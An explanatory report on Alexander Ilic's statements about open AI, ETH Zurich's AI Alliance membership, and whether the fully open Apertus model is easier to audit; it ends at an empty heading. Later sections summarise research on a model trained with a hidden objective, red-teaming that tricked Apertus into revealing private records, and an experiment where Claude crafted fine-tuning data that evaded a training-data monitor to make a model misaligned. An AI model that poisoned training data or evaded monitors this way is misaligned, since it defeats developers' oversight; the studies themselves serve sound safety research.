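# Alexander Ilic on open-weight models, transparency and the AI Alliance

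## What has Alexander Ilic said about open and closed AI?

Alexander Ilic is a Swiss-German entrepreneur and researcher who co-founded and directs the ETH AI Center, ETH Zurich's hub for artificial intelligence research. He wants AI research to happen in the open, with researchers training new language models transparently as well as reviewing existing ones. ETH Zurich was a founding member of the AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched in December 2023 to promote open AI. People disagree more widely about how much of an AI model its developer should publish. Those who favour openness expect more scrutiny and less dependence on a few firms, while those who favour closed models worry about misuse and about releases that nobody can take back.

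Ilic came to the subject from business. He holds a master's degree from the Technical University of Munich and a doctorate from ETH Zurich, and he co-founded Dacuda, a start-up in computer vision (software that interprets images). Magic Leap, an American augmented-reality company, bought Dacuda in 2017, and Ilic then headed Magic Leap Switzerland until August 2020. He built up research centres in Zurich and Lausanne, according to *Alexander Ilic*, a profile by GESDA, a Geneva foundation for science and diplomacy. Two months after he left, ETH Zurich opened the AI Center with Ilic as executive director and a core of 29 professors from seven departments, according to *New centre for AI research opens at ETH Zurich* (2020) by ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers. Andreas Krause, a professor of machine learning, chairs the centre.

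Ilic's known statements on openness would fit on a page or two, and most come from one interview in 2023. They are general and leave out much of the current debate about open models.

### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

A language model uses a very long list of numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. The model learns these weights from large amounts of text during training, and they determine how it responds afterwards. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

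The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, so outsiders can use the model only by sending text to the developer's service and getting text back. Anthropic's Claude is a current example. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. The French company Mistral's recent Large models are examples. A user can run such a model on a private machine and can fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller set of data to change its behaviour. But the user may have no way to find out what text the model learned from.

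A fully open model comes with its weights, its training code, and either its training data or the means to reconstruct that data. ETH Zurich and EPFL, its sister university in Lausanne, promised such a model in the EPFL AI Center's *A language model built for the public good*. They named it Apertus, and the EPFL AI Center's *Apertus 1.5* describes the current version.

Many people call both kinds of downloadable model "open source", which makes Ilic easy to misread. He mostly talks about open research and open data, and an open-weight model can come without either.

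### Access for small firms

Ilic made his first public statements as director in Swissinfo's *Artificial intelligence won’t replace humans*, an interview from soon after the centre opened. He said he wanted AI to be trustworthy, inclusive and widely accessible. He meant by inclusive that developers should involve different population groups equally and respect individual rights, and by accessible that AI should serve small and medium-sized companies as well as large ones.

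None of this requires open weights. A small firm can rent a closed model by the month, which gives it enough access for many purposes. Ilic's later concern with how researchers train models is separate and does not follow from this.

The same interviewer asked Ilic who should get access to certain AI technologies, giving military applications as an example, and how far the centre would advise companies on how the things they build are used. Ilic replied that technology "is not simply neutral" and that whoever designs something new has a certain responsibility. He wanted European values to influence how people develop AI applications. Asked how, he said the centre would set a good example and train people who would take those values into the world.

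This is the closest he comes to addressing misuse, but his answer is about the people who build a technology rather than those who get hold of it. The developer of a closed model can refuse a customer, but once the weights are public, even a well-meaning developer has no such control over who downloads them.

### The letter that asked for a pause

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, its newest model, that same month. More than 31,000 people have signed the letter.

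The signatories observed that AI systems were becoming competitive with humans at general tasks. They argued that laboratories were racing to build ever more powerful systems that nobody, including the builders, could understand, predict or reliably control, and that unelected technology executives should not make decisions this important. They said developers should build powerful systems only once they could be confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable, with stronger grounds for confidence required where the potential effects were greater. OpenAI had written that independent review before training might become important "at some point", and the signatories replied that this point had come.

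The signatories wanted laboratories and independent experts to use the six months to write shared safety protocols for designing and developing advanced AI, which outside experts would audit and oversee. The protocols should ensure that systems following them were safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". If the laboratories would not stop quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Beyond the pause, they called for new regulators, liability for harm, public money for safety research and a working system of auditing and certification.

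The proposal was narrower than the Swiss interviewer's word "freeze" suggests. The signatories said they did not want to halt AI development in general, and they asked for more work on making existing systems interpretable, transparent and trustworthy. Nine days later, in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the organisers added that the pause would bind only a very small pool of developers. They suggested setting the threshold by the amount of computation used in a training run, because most researchers regarded it as a good proxy for how powerful the model will be.

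The letter contains almost nothing about open weights. Its only relevant phrase is a request for systems to "track model leaks", which makes sense only if some models should stay under their developers' control.

### Krause's argument about secrecy

In *A development freeze would jeopardise transparency*, ETH News asked Krause and Ilic together about the letter. Both opposed the pause, but for different reasons, and the transparency argument in the headline is Krause's.

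Krause doubted that anyone could enforce a pause, given the commercial and strategic interests at stake. He thought it was hard even to define what the letter would restrict without distorting competition. He also said that nobody could stop developers from continuing in secret. Work that had been largely open would then be hidden, and outsiders would find it virtually impossible to learn what data a model had been trained on and what bias or flaws it had picked up from that data. He added that there were already signs of this.

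That last remark weakens the argument somewhat. OpenAI had just released GPT-4 without disclosing its training data, though no pause was in force. Competition had been enough to produce secrecy, so a pause could at most have added to it. The organisers also had a partial reply on enforcement. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to track large pools of computing power, which are harder to hide than a research programme. No one knows whether that would have worked. The laboratories did not pause, and by September the Future of Life Institute had turned to regulation in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023).

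### What Ilic argued

Ilic agreed with the interviewer's suggestion that a freeze was not a good idea, because he saw "big question marks" over the trustworthiness, reliability and interpretability of the language models then in use. (Interpretability is how well people can work out why a model produced a given output.) He said researchers therefore needed to study these properties more and question them critically across disciplines.

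Ilic's answer is a sound case for more research, but it doesn't work as an objection to this particular pause. The signatories also thought that nobody understood the models well enough, and they asked for research on the same properties, but they drew a different conclusion. His premise would count against the pause only if researchers had to train systems more powerful than GPT-4 to answer these questions. He did not argue for that in the interview, and it is not obvious. Models that already existed in March 2023 offered years of work to anyone interested in their reliability, and university groups were not among the handful of developers the pause would have bound.

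People could support both the letter and public, open research. Holger Hoos, a computer scientist who signed it, wants something close to what Ilic wants. In the Humboldt Foundation's *Europe must invest in AI now*, Hoos called for a "CERN for AI", a European research centre open to the whole world and working for the public good.

Ilic's second theme was that research was moving "behind closed doors". He wanted the ETH AI Center to counteract this through open cooperation between universities, industry and start-ups, especially where AI meets other disciplines such as medicine and the humanities. The measure he named was a fellowship programme to bring talented researchers to Zurich. He was describing how scientists should work, not calling for open weights, since a laboratory could do everything he listed without releasing a model.

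The interviewer then raised the letter's safety protocols, and Ilic gave his longest answer. He called testing procedures and certification an important issue that people "must" pursue "in the context of specific applications". At its opening, the ETH AI Center showed an app that uses four indicators to predict jaundice in newborn babies 48 hours before the first symptoms. An app like that has a known purpose, so testers can check its predictions against which babies develop jaundice. The signatories were worried about general systems whose abilities their own makers could not foresee, and they wanted checks on design and training before anyone had settled on a use. Certifying applications one at a time does not address that worry, and Ilic did not say why he preferred that approach.

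Ilic said that researchers should also "train new language models transparently" and shape the field, rather than only audit and review existing models developed by others. He said that training new models transparently was the only way to ensure that systems become more trustworthy, safe and reliable.

"The only way" is too strong, and he offered no evidence for it. A developer who learns of a flaw from an outside audit can fix it, and the system is then more reliable than it was. There is a better claim nearby, which his examples support. An auditor comes to a finished model and can report a bias. The people who train a model choose what goes into it, and can deal with the bias at its source. Ilic proposed that researchers build open data sets on different cultural and linguistic groups. He also proposed that they pay attention to the cultural backgrounds of the people who give a model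 feedback. (Developers commonly have people rate a model's answers and then train the model towards the answers those people prefer, so it matters who they are.)

Both examples are about data, and they give the best clue to what Ilic meant by "transparently", which he did not define. By this standard, a model with secret training data would do badly even if its weights were downloadable, and a model with published data might do rather well even if its weights were withheld. His position in 2023 was thus closer to the idea of a fully open model than an open-weight one, although he used neither term and did not mention weights.

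His last argument was that the technology giants pursue commercial interests and will tend to concentrate on the biggest markets and the cultures and languages that go with them. This was his reason for the centre's membership of ELLIS, through which it hoped to shape AI according to European values. He thought no one could force commercial providers to collect more diverse data, but researchers could make it easier for them by handling data openly.

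This seems to be his strongest point. It gives a public institution a reason to train a model even if companies build better ones, since a company that serves its largest customers well may never support a small language. It doesn't really answer the letter, however, because a public model for small languages could have gone ahead during the pause. The signatories also wanted governments to step in if companies would not stop, whereas Ilic hoped to influence companies by giving them something useful.

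On jobs, he expected people who can work with AI to replace others more often than AI itself would, and he compared the worry to earlier ones about industrialisation and digitalisation. Krause complained that the letter mixed serious risks, such as misinformation, with the "science fiction" of machines taking over. Ilic neither joined in nor objected, so his view of the signatories' central fear, a loss of human control, is not on record. His own proposal does not address that fear, because a team can publish its data, code and methods and still have a system it cannot predict.

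In the interview, Ilic did not say that outsiders can audit an open-weight model more safely or more thoroughly than a closed one. He also did not discuss what someone might do with released weights. People might expect an advocate of openness to raise both points.

### Statements since 2023

Ilic is not known to have gone further since. In January 2024 the ETH AI Center helped launch AI House Davos, a venue for debates during the World Economic Forum. In a statement for the occasion, published in Cyber Valley's *Join the global forum for AI progress at AI House Davos*, Ilic said AI should be "accessible, trustworthy, and safe for everybody". He had told Swissinfo roughly the same thing about three years earlier, without the word "safe".

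One session at the Davos event, which Ilic's centre had co-founded, dealt with open source and safety. The announcement, Cyber Valley's *AI House Davos*, weighed the value of open source for innovation and scrutiny against the fear that powerful technologies with both civilian and harmful uses would spread without limit. There is no statement from Ilic on the misuse problem.

He later became one of two executive co-directors of the institute that runs the Swiss AI Initiative, the programme behind Apertus. In the institute's founding announcement, ETH Board's *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*, the remarks about openness and transparency come from Christian Wolfrum, ETH Zurich's vice president for research, and Ana Klimovic, a professor of computer science there. Ilic was due to speak at the Public AI Congress in Paris on 11 February 2025, a likely place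 for him to have said more. ENS-PSL's *Alexander Ilic*, his entry in the programme, lists the room and time but not what the talk covered.

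## What did ETH Zurich join when it joined the AI Alliance?

On 5 December 2023, some months after Ilic complained that AI research was becoming less open, IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance with more than 50 member organisations, including ETH Zurich. The Alliance was a loose coalition that required little of its members and did not oblige any of them to release a model. ETH Zurich later released one, but the money and computing power came from a Swiss programme that it had announced with EPFL the day before the Alliance launched.

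### Aims and absentees

The AI Alliance's members included NASA, CERN, more than a dozen universities, and chipmakers such as AMD and Intel. At its launch, the alliance set out six kinds of project. Members would build benchmarks and a catalogue of vetted safety tools, advance open foundation models (large models, trained on broad data, that others adapt to many uses), and write software to help AI run on a wider range of chips. They would also support teaching and research, inform the public and policymakers about risks and regulation, and encourage safe open development through events and similar efforts.

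Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were absent from the AI Alliance. Lazzaro (2023) pointed out in *Meta and IBM's new AI Alliance wants to redefine the 'open' debate* that all three had taken a closed approach. In July, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had announced their own body, the Frontier Model Forum, which also promised "safe and responsible development", according to PYMNTS's *IBM, Meta Launch 50+ Member Alliance Promoting Open-Source AI Development*.

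The founders did not attack these companies by name in the launch text, but some members came closer. Rohan Malhotra, who runs the insurance technology firm Roadzen, welcomed the contrast with AI "tightly controlled by a few entities". Axios' *Open source AI fights back* (2023) described the launch as a shot at the makers of closed models, who in the Alliance's view were distracting people from immediate risks. OpenAI and Google's answer, the South China Morning Post reported, was that a developer with full control of a model can keep it away from people who would misuse it. At the start, the Alliance had only a thin plan for preventing misuse. It had no governing board yet, and Axios reported that it was relying on guidance from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit and fellow member.

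The Alliance had also not decided what "open" meant. Sriram Raghavan, a vice president at IBM Research, told Lazzaro that he did not want to say it had a view, and that a working group would define different levels of openness. Three months later, the Alliance's slides for a NASA workshop, *NASA SMD Workshop* (2024), divided openness in models and tools into four elements: the data processing pipelines, the weights, the tooling and the best practices. The training data itself was not among them, although the Alliance had a working area for open models and data. Ilic's few concrete proposals in 2023 had been mostly about data.

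### Who the member was

The member was the university. IBM and Meta listed ETH Zurich and EPFL separately and did not list the ETH AI Center.

Dozens of members supplied quotations for the launch, but ETH Zurich did not. EPFL's came from the two directors of its AI Center, who said the school was committed to "open, transparent, and safe development of AI". Martin Vechev, a professor at ETH Zurich, was quoted on behalf of INSAIT, a Bulgarian research institute of which he was scientific director. No statement by Ilic or the ETH AI Center about joining has been found. Membership fits what Ilic had said about open cooperation between universities and industry, but there is no evidence that he proposed it, negotiated it or had a view on it.

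How ETH Zurich joined is also unclear. The Technical University of Munich's *Developing responsible and trustworthy AI* (2023) reports that the university signed a letter of intent with IBM. ETH Zurich may have done something similar. The title of founding member reveals little about a university's role. The University at Buffalo joined with a second group in February 2024, but the director of its AI institute still called it a founding member in the university's *UB joins AI Alliance* (2024).

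### What members had to do

The launch text does not require members to release weights, publish data or stop building closed models. Axios reported that members had committed to work on open foundation models, but the founders wrote only that the AI Alliance "plans to start or enhance" projects with that aim, which leaves open who would do the work. In the March 2024 slides, the Alliance told prospective members that they would choose projects "based solely on their interest and priorities".

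The current terms are a little more definite, though they may be newer than ETH Zurich's membership. In *How are member organizations expected to contribute to the Alliance?*, the AI Alliance asks each organisation to take an active part in at least one area or project, or to support the community. It charges no fee for ordinary membership and expects time, talent or other resources instead. A university could apparently meet these terms by sending a few researchers to regular meetings.

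If a member contributes a project, it has to accept a permissive licence, which lets others reuse the work with few conditions. The member can keep ownership and control, since the AI Alliance runs some projects itself and only supports others. Members also choose what to contribute, so a company could contribute a testing tool and keep its best model closed without breaking these rules.

The AI Alliance's first two working groups began in early 2024. The safety tools group was to publish guidance, improve the software that checks models for security threats and leaks of sensitive data, and agree on benchmarks for testing models and applications. The policy group was to speak to policymakers on behalf of developers who rely on open source. Any part ETH Zurich took in either group is hard to trace. The university's only named role in the Alliance is a board seat that came later.

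### What the founders stood to gain

IBM and Meta had business reasons to favour openness. Weiss (2023) saw the Alliance's launch as an apparent attempt to challenge the dominance of OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Meta earns its money from advertising, so it loses little by giving a model away, and a free model makes it harder for rivals to charge for access to theirs. IBM sells software and services to companies and does better if no single supplier controls the models those companies use.

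The hardware aim looks similar. In the slides, the AI Alliance named the pull of CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, as a difficulty, and proposed making it easier to move work between chips from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and IBM. All of these companies except Nvidia were members. The five example projects in the slides all came from Meta or IBM. One was the IBM Policy Lab, which the Alliance described as part of IBM's government relations programme.

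The timing may also have mattered. The Alliance launched a day before what were meant to be the final talks on the European Union's AI Act, where the main dispute was how to regulate foundation models. An alliance that included CERN, NASA and ETH Zurich could make a more disinterested case to lawmakers than IBM and Meta could alone. ETH Zurich's name was therefore useful to the founders, whether or not its researchers did any work for the Alliance. The case could still be right, and a public university can want open models for reasons unrelated to market share.

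The Alliance's founders counted Llama 2, Meta's language model of July 2023, among the open models that members had created, but it was far from fully open. It was an open-weight model, which anyone who accepted Meta's licence could download. The licence required companies that already had more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, and it barred everyone from using the model's output to improve other language models. Meta also did not publish the training data. Lazzaro quoted researchers who had called Meta's claim that Llama 2 was open source "contested, shallow, and borderline dishonest", and suspected that Meta was trying to change the ideals of open source instead of meeting them.

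Meta did not promise to keep releasing weights either. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, said at the launch that the Alliance would help everyone make progress "whether models are shared openly or not". So the Alliance gave its members no assurance that Meta would release the weights of its later models, and it could not stop Meta from withholding them.

### The Swiss programme of the same week

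ETH Zurich and EPFL announced the Swiss AI Initiative on 4 December 2023, the day before the Alliance's launch. The two universities planned to use ten million GPU hours over twelve months, according to EPFL's *Joint initiative for trustworthy AI* (2024). (A GPU is the type of chip on which developers train most AI models, and a single one would need more than 1,100 years to do that much work.) They would use Alps, a new supercomputer with 10,000 GPUs at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in Lugano. More than 75 professors had signed up.

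The universities were also more specific about openness than the Alliance was. Jan Hesthaven, then EPFL's provost, said that everyone must be able to understand how the models were trained and what sort of data went into them. This requirement is close to the definition of a fully open model and to what Ilic had asked for in the spring.

ETH Zurich's Christian Wolfrum gave independence as a reason, saying that science had to lead in this field "rather than leaving it to a few multinational corporations". A day later, his university appeared on the member list of the AI Alliance, a coalition led by two multinational corporations. A university can share tools with IBM and still want its own model, but the timing suggests that ETH Zurich was not counting on the Alliance for its independence.

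The following year the two universities founded the Swiss National AI Institute to run the initiative. The ETH Board, which supervises both universities, set aside 20 million Swiss francs to fund the initiative from 2025 to 2028, in addition to money from the universities and outside funders. The institute's task was to build Switzerland's first national foundation model for language, and the ETH Board spoke of models with more than 50 billion parameters (roughly, the weights). Researchers would open-source their models "whenever possible".

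Ilic and his fellow executive co-director, Scarlet Schwiderski-Grosche of the EPFL AI Center, run the institute's operations. Others set the scientific direction. A steering committee decides strategy and who gets resources, and its six voting members are all professors, including Krause and EPFL's Martin Jaggi, according to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Organization*. Ilic sits on the executive committee. He therefore helps run the programme that produced Apertus, but crediting him with Apertus's design choices would require further evidence.

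The Alliance is not known to have given ETH Zurich a comparable grant or allocation of computing time. When Raghavan spoke of "double-digit billion dollars" of research capacity across the Alliance, he was adding up what the members already had. The university's work with IBM is also separate from the Alliance. In March 2026 the two began a ten-year research programme on algorithms for AI and quantum computing, which IBM (2026) presented as a partnership between the company and the university.

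### The Alliance since 2025

In June 2025 the Alliance, which then had more than 180 members, became two non-profits. A research and education lab would manage scientific and open-source projects, while a technology and advocacy association would work on policy and industry standards. The association charges dues, which the AI Alliance says pay for policy work and advocacy, including some lobbying. Anthony Annunziata of IBM was to co-chair both boards with someone from Meta. The AI Alliance (2025) promised ETH Zurich a seat on the lab's board but did not name who would fill it.

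It is not clear that anyone ever represented ETH Zurich on the AI Alliance's boards. In April 2026, the Alliance's *Leadership* page still had "To be announced" beside ETH Zurich and Meta. By August, the Alliance no longer listed either of them on its boards. By late November, Annunziata was gone from the *Leadership* page too, which left the association's board with no listed members. The Alliance gave no reason, and a half-finished web page could explain part of this. IBM is certainly still involved, but ETH Zurich's role is less visible. The Alliance's head for Europe works at IBM's research laboratory in Zurich, and in November the Alliance's *Blogs* carried joint work by IBM and two Indian partners.

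The coalition has since grown to 205 member organisations in 29 countries, with more than 30 open projects, according to Stony Brook University's *The Next Era of the AI Alliance*. The largest is Project Tapestry, which the Alliance launched in April 2026 with Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, as chief science adviser. The plan is for institutions in different countries to train one shared model. Each trains on its own data and sends out only the updated weights, which the project merges, so no sensitive data has to leave its owner. Every partner may then adapt the result into a model it controls.

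LeCun's argument for the project resembles Ilic's case for training new models. In the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry*, LeCun says that open-weight models are everywhere, but a few companies still make the decisions that shape them, and "Most of the world downloads the result."

Tapestry is still at an early stage. By 1 September 2026, four sites in India, Australia and the United States had trained and tuned shared models without moving their data. Merging the weights half as often, with the same total amount of training, made the result about a third worse. The team plans to train a small model from scratch by the end of 2026 and to attempt a frontier model from the summer of 2027, if it can find the computing power, data and money. The AI Alliance does not name ETH Zurich or Meta among the project's partners.

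Ilic has proposed culturally diverse open data sets, but an early result from the Tapestry team suggests that collecting such data will not be enough to make a model act differently. After the team trained a model further on culturally specific data, the model's answers to surveys about values changed, but its behaviour in open-ended use did not change significantly. This is only one result, and better data may still help a model with a small language.

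## Can outsiders check an open model better than a closed one?

Ilic said in 2023 that training new models transparently was the only way to make them more trustworthy. Apertus allows a partial test of that claim because its developers published nearly everything about it. The results so far are mixed. Outsiders have traced some of Apertus's faults to particular stages of training, which they could not do with a closed model. But they found those faults by asking the model questions, which also works on closed models.

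### What each kind of access allows

An auditor with the weakest access can only send a model queries and read its outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least this much, because outputs are concrete evidence about the system. Queries are easy to repeat, and the auditor doesn't need to know how the model works inside. However, the developer of a closed model may change it between tests or put a filter in front of it, and the auditor may not be able to tell. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that queries alone are not enough.

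An auditor with the weights has a copy that nobody else can alter, so a second auditor can repeat a test on the same version. Auditors can also see the exact probability the model gives to each possible next word, record its internal computations as it answers a question, and fine-tune a copy to see how easily its behaviour changes. But they still don't know what text the model learned from.

With the data and code, auditors can search the training text for the source of a bias or a recited passage and read the rules the developers used to select that text. If the developers also publish checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), auditors can find when a behaviour appeared. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026), a study of how readily models reproduce text they have learned, points out that tracing an output to its source requires the whole training corpus.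 Its experiments used models with public training data.

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published an experiment in which they trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams, none of which knew the objective, to investigate the model. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send queries, did not. Four teams are too few to settle much, and they may have differed in skill, but the result fits what Casper and colleagues had argued.

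### Finding a leaked test question

Developers compare models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions. A model whose training data included the questions may score well because it has memorized the answers. Suppose an auditor suspects this of a particular model.

With queries alone, the auditor can type the first half of a question and see whether the model completes it word for word. They can also change names and numbers in the questions and see whether the score falls. An exact completion of a long, distinctive question is strong evidence of a leak. A lower score is weaker evidence, since the new questions may be harder. If the model doesn't complete any of the questions, it may still have been trained on them.

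With the weights, the auditor can measure the probability the model assigns to the whole benchmark in its published order, then compare it with the probabilities for many shuffled orders. A model that was never trained on the benchmark should not consistently assign a higher probability to the published order, so if it does, that suggests a leak. Some closed services report probabilities too, but the developer can withdraw them. Even a clear result does not show how the questions got into the training data.

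An auditor who has the training data can search it for benchmark questions. In *Apertus*, the model's technical report, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe doing this with their own post-training data, the examples that teach a model to follow instructions after it has learned from raw text. They searched for any run of eight tokens (words or pieces of words) that a training example shared with a benchmark question. For each match, they added up the overlapping stretches of at least five tokens and removed the example if the total was more than half the length of the benchmark question.

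This search found hundreds of benchmark problems that appeared in the training data in another language. One was a fraction to simplify, with the same formula in both places but the instruction in English in the training data and in Urdu in the benchmark. In a trial on one set of training data, removing the matches changed the average score over 13 benchmarks from 0.442 to 0.443, so leaks had not inflated it much. Outsiders can check the developers' claim that the final data is clean by downloading it and repeating the search with a stricter rule.

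Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Getting Your Indices in a Row* that even the data of fully open models is "all but inscrutable" to most scientists because there is so much of it. They used the Alps supercomputer to build a full-text search index of 8.6 trillion of Apertus's 15.2 trillion training tokens, about twice the size of the largest earlier index of its kind. All four researchers also contributed to Apertus, so they were not really outsiders, but they published their code for others to use.

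A search that finds the benchmark question proves that it was in the training data. Finding nothing is weaker evidence that it was absent, because more than 40 percent of the text is not indexed and the question may appear in different words. *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in checking whether a model's training data contained the answers to certain questions. The researchers retrieved documents by keyword and had a language model judge up to 100 of them for each question. If none of those contained the answer and more documents remained, they discarded the question because they could not tell whether the answer was in the rest.

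### How Apertus was trained

The technical report names Martin Jaggi, Imanol Schlag and Antoine Bosselut as the project's leads, and Ilic as one of twelve advisers. The team trained two versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages. About 40 percent of the text was not in English. Hernández-Cano and colleagues called the larger version the first fully open model at this scale. They released the weights, the code, checkpoints saved during training and scripts to rebuild the data, and said this made audits possible at every step of development.

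Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell automated programs which pages not to copy. Developers who respect these files usually check them only when they copy a page. The Apertus team instead applied the January 2025 versions of the files to copies going back to 2013, which removed about 8 percent of the English text and 4 percent of the text in other languages. They checked the million largest English-language sites and the million largest in other languages. If they could not get a site's file, even because the site had gone offline, they treated its text as usable.

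The filter for personal data was also limited. It looked for email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers, but not names or home addresses. Critics can object to these rules because the team published them. For Apertus 1.5, which also handles images and sound, the team keeps a public spreadsheet of its data decisions, according to that version's technical report. The team applies opt-outs to images when it knows which page they came from, but otherwise relies on the filtering that the publishers of the image and audio data have already done.

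A model that reproduces its training text verbatim may breach copyright or reveal private information. To limit this, the team used Goldfish loss, a method other researchers had proposed in 2024. In ordinary training, the model gives a probability to every possible next token at each position in a passage. The training program computes a penalty, called the loss, which is larger when the model gave the actual next token a low probability, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. If a passage comes up often enough, the model may learn to reproduce it.

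With Goldfish loss, the program leaves about one token in fifty out of the penalty:

L(θ) = −(1/|G|) · Σᵢ Gᵢ · log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the token at position i, and P is the probability a model with weights θ assigns to that token, given the tokens before it. Gᵢ is 1 if the program counts the token and 0 if it skips it, and |G| is the number of tokens it counts. The model still uses the skipped tokens as context for later ones, but the program never corrects the model's predictions of them.

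The program has to skip the same tokens every time a passage comes up, or the model would learn on the second reading what it had missed on the first. The program decides whether to skip each token using a number, called a hash, computed from the 50 tokens before it. Identical passages therefore always get the same gaps, about ten in every 500 tokens. When the model later starts to reproduce the passage, it has to guess at each gap, and a wrong guess tends to make the rest differ from the original.

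To test the method, the team inserted passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of free electronic books, into the training data between 1 and 128 times each. They then gave the trained models the start of a passage and compared the next 500 tokens with the original. This test is demanding because, as *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* found, a model that seldom recites in ordinary use may still do so when given the opening words. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the Apertus models scored about 0.18, roughly the same as for books they had never seen.

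The method failed in some cases. Of 10,672 passages, the models reproduced 22 with a score of at least 0.7, all from famous works such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the US Constitution. These works appear all over the web in slightly different layouts. A different line break changes the hash and moves the gaps, so the model can learn from one copy what the program skipped in another. This would have been hard to work out without the training data.

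Goldfish loss also makes it harder for the auditor to check for a leaked benchmark. Because the method discourages recitation, a model trained with it may fail to complete a question it has seen many times. The team tested long literary passages, so results may differ for short questions. Even so, searching Apertus's training data gives better evidence than a recitation test.

### What outsiders have found in Apertus

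The team's own tests had already given some reason for caution. The larger Apertus model scored 31.9 on HarmBench, which measures how often a model complies with harmful requests, while EuroLLM-22B, another fully open model, scored 8.0.

In November 2026, an outside researcher tested whether Apertus 1.5 and five other families of models would reveal private information. Otroshi Shahreza (2026), in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, gave the models the invented records of three people, in settings such as a hospital portal or a tax office. The instructions identified one person as the logged-in user and forbade the model to reveal anything about the others. When the user asked directly for another person's social security number and diagnosis, the larger Apertus model revealed private information in 4 percent of cases and the smaller in 26 percent. When the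 user stated a wrong number or diagnosis and asked the model to correct it, the rates were 95 and 96 percent.

The same trick worked on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B in 10 percent of cases and never on Google's Gemma 4 31B. Both are open-weight models with undisclosed training data. Publishing more about Apertus evidently did not make it better at protecting confidential information. The test covered only the models, and a real hospital should have access controls that keep other patients' records away from the model.

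Anyone able to send queries could have found this fault, but the published checkpoints also let Otroshi Shahreza test the smaller Apertus after each stage of post-training. It gave in to the false corrections in 71 percent of cases after learning from example conversations, 82 percent after training on tasks with automatically checked answers, such as mathematics and code, and 97 percent after training on preferred answers. A last stage, meant to align the model with the developers' charter, made little difference. The developers now know which stages made the problem worse. None of the 349,300 prompts used in the training on automatically checked tasks concerned safety, which may be part of the reason.

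Apertus 1.5 can also write out its reasoning before it answers. With this switched on, the smaller version exposed protected data in the reasoning or the answer in 87 percent of complete replies, compared with 69 percent with it off. People who run an open-weight model can read all of this reasoning, whereas a closed service may show only a summary.

Investigating some of the other faults requires searching the training data. Between 1926 and 1973 the Swiss foundation Pro Juventute took about 600 Yenish children from their families. When Otroshi Shahreza asked about the programme by its official name, which presents it as relief work, most models described it as a children's charity. When asked what had happened to Yenish children, the smaller Apertus model mostly described the removals, so it had learned the history but did not connect it with the name. An auditor could search the training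 text for the official name and check how the pages that use it describe the programme.

The smaller Apertus also showed bias when a story gave no clue about who was to blame. It picked the person who fitted a stereotype in 28 percent of cases and the other person in 2 percent. Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* likewise points to bias in Apertus despite its makers' efforts at transparency.

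### What publication leaves unexplained

People can have a model's weights and still not understand it, and outsiders will often understand it no better than the people who built it. The Apertus team had the weights, the data, the code and a record of the whole training run, but could not explain why the larger model failed to improve as expected near the end of pretraining. By then they had begun to reduce the learning rate, which sets how far the program adjusts the weights at each step, and the smaller model had responded as expected. Their main guess was that the larger model's learning rate had been too low to begin with.

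People who read published code can also miss problems in it. *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of April 2026* describes a test on 11 AI safety research projects with sabotaged code. The best AI auditor scored 0.77 at telling sabotaged code from sound code, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People working with an AI assistant did slightly worse.

Data may be the hardest part to check, and it matters most to Ilic's argument because he emphasised open data so heavily. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude to write fine-tuning examples that would make a small test model misaligned, so that it pursued aims its developers did not intend. The data also had to pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses to screen its own training data. Claude could practise against the monitor and, given enough attempts, it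 succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play, where a person reading the data could miss it too.

The experiment was deliberately one-sided, since ordinary training data does not come from an opponent who has practised against the filter. Screening is also only one of several defences Anthropic uses. But the result shows that training data that looks clean does not guarantee a safe model. This also applies to closed models, whose developers rely on screening too.

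Better tools may partly solve this problem. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tests whether AI models can predict from training data how a model will misbehave, and whether those predictions help to remove the worst examples. The researchers tested their method on UltraChat, a public set of conversations that already passes OpenAI's filter for fine-tuning data. On a multiple-choice test of misalignment, the method did best on three of the four models they trained and tied with a simpler filter on the other. It evidently caught harmful examples that OpenAI's filter had missed. UltraChat's creators were not trying to evade a monitor, as Claude was, so the method might do worse on data like Claude's. Outsiders also need access to the training data to use such tools.

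### Access by permission

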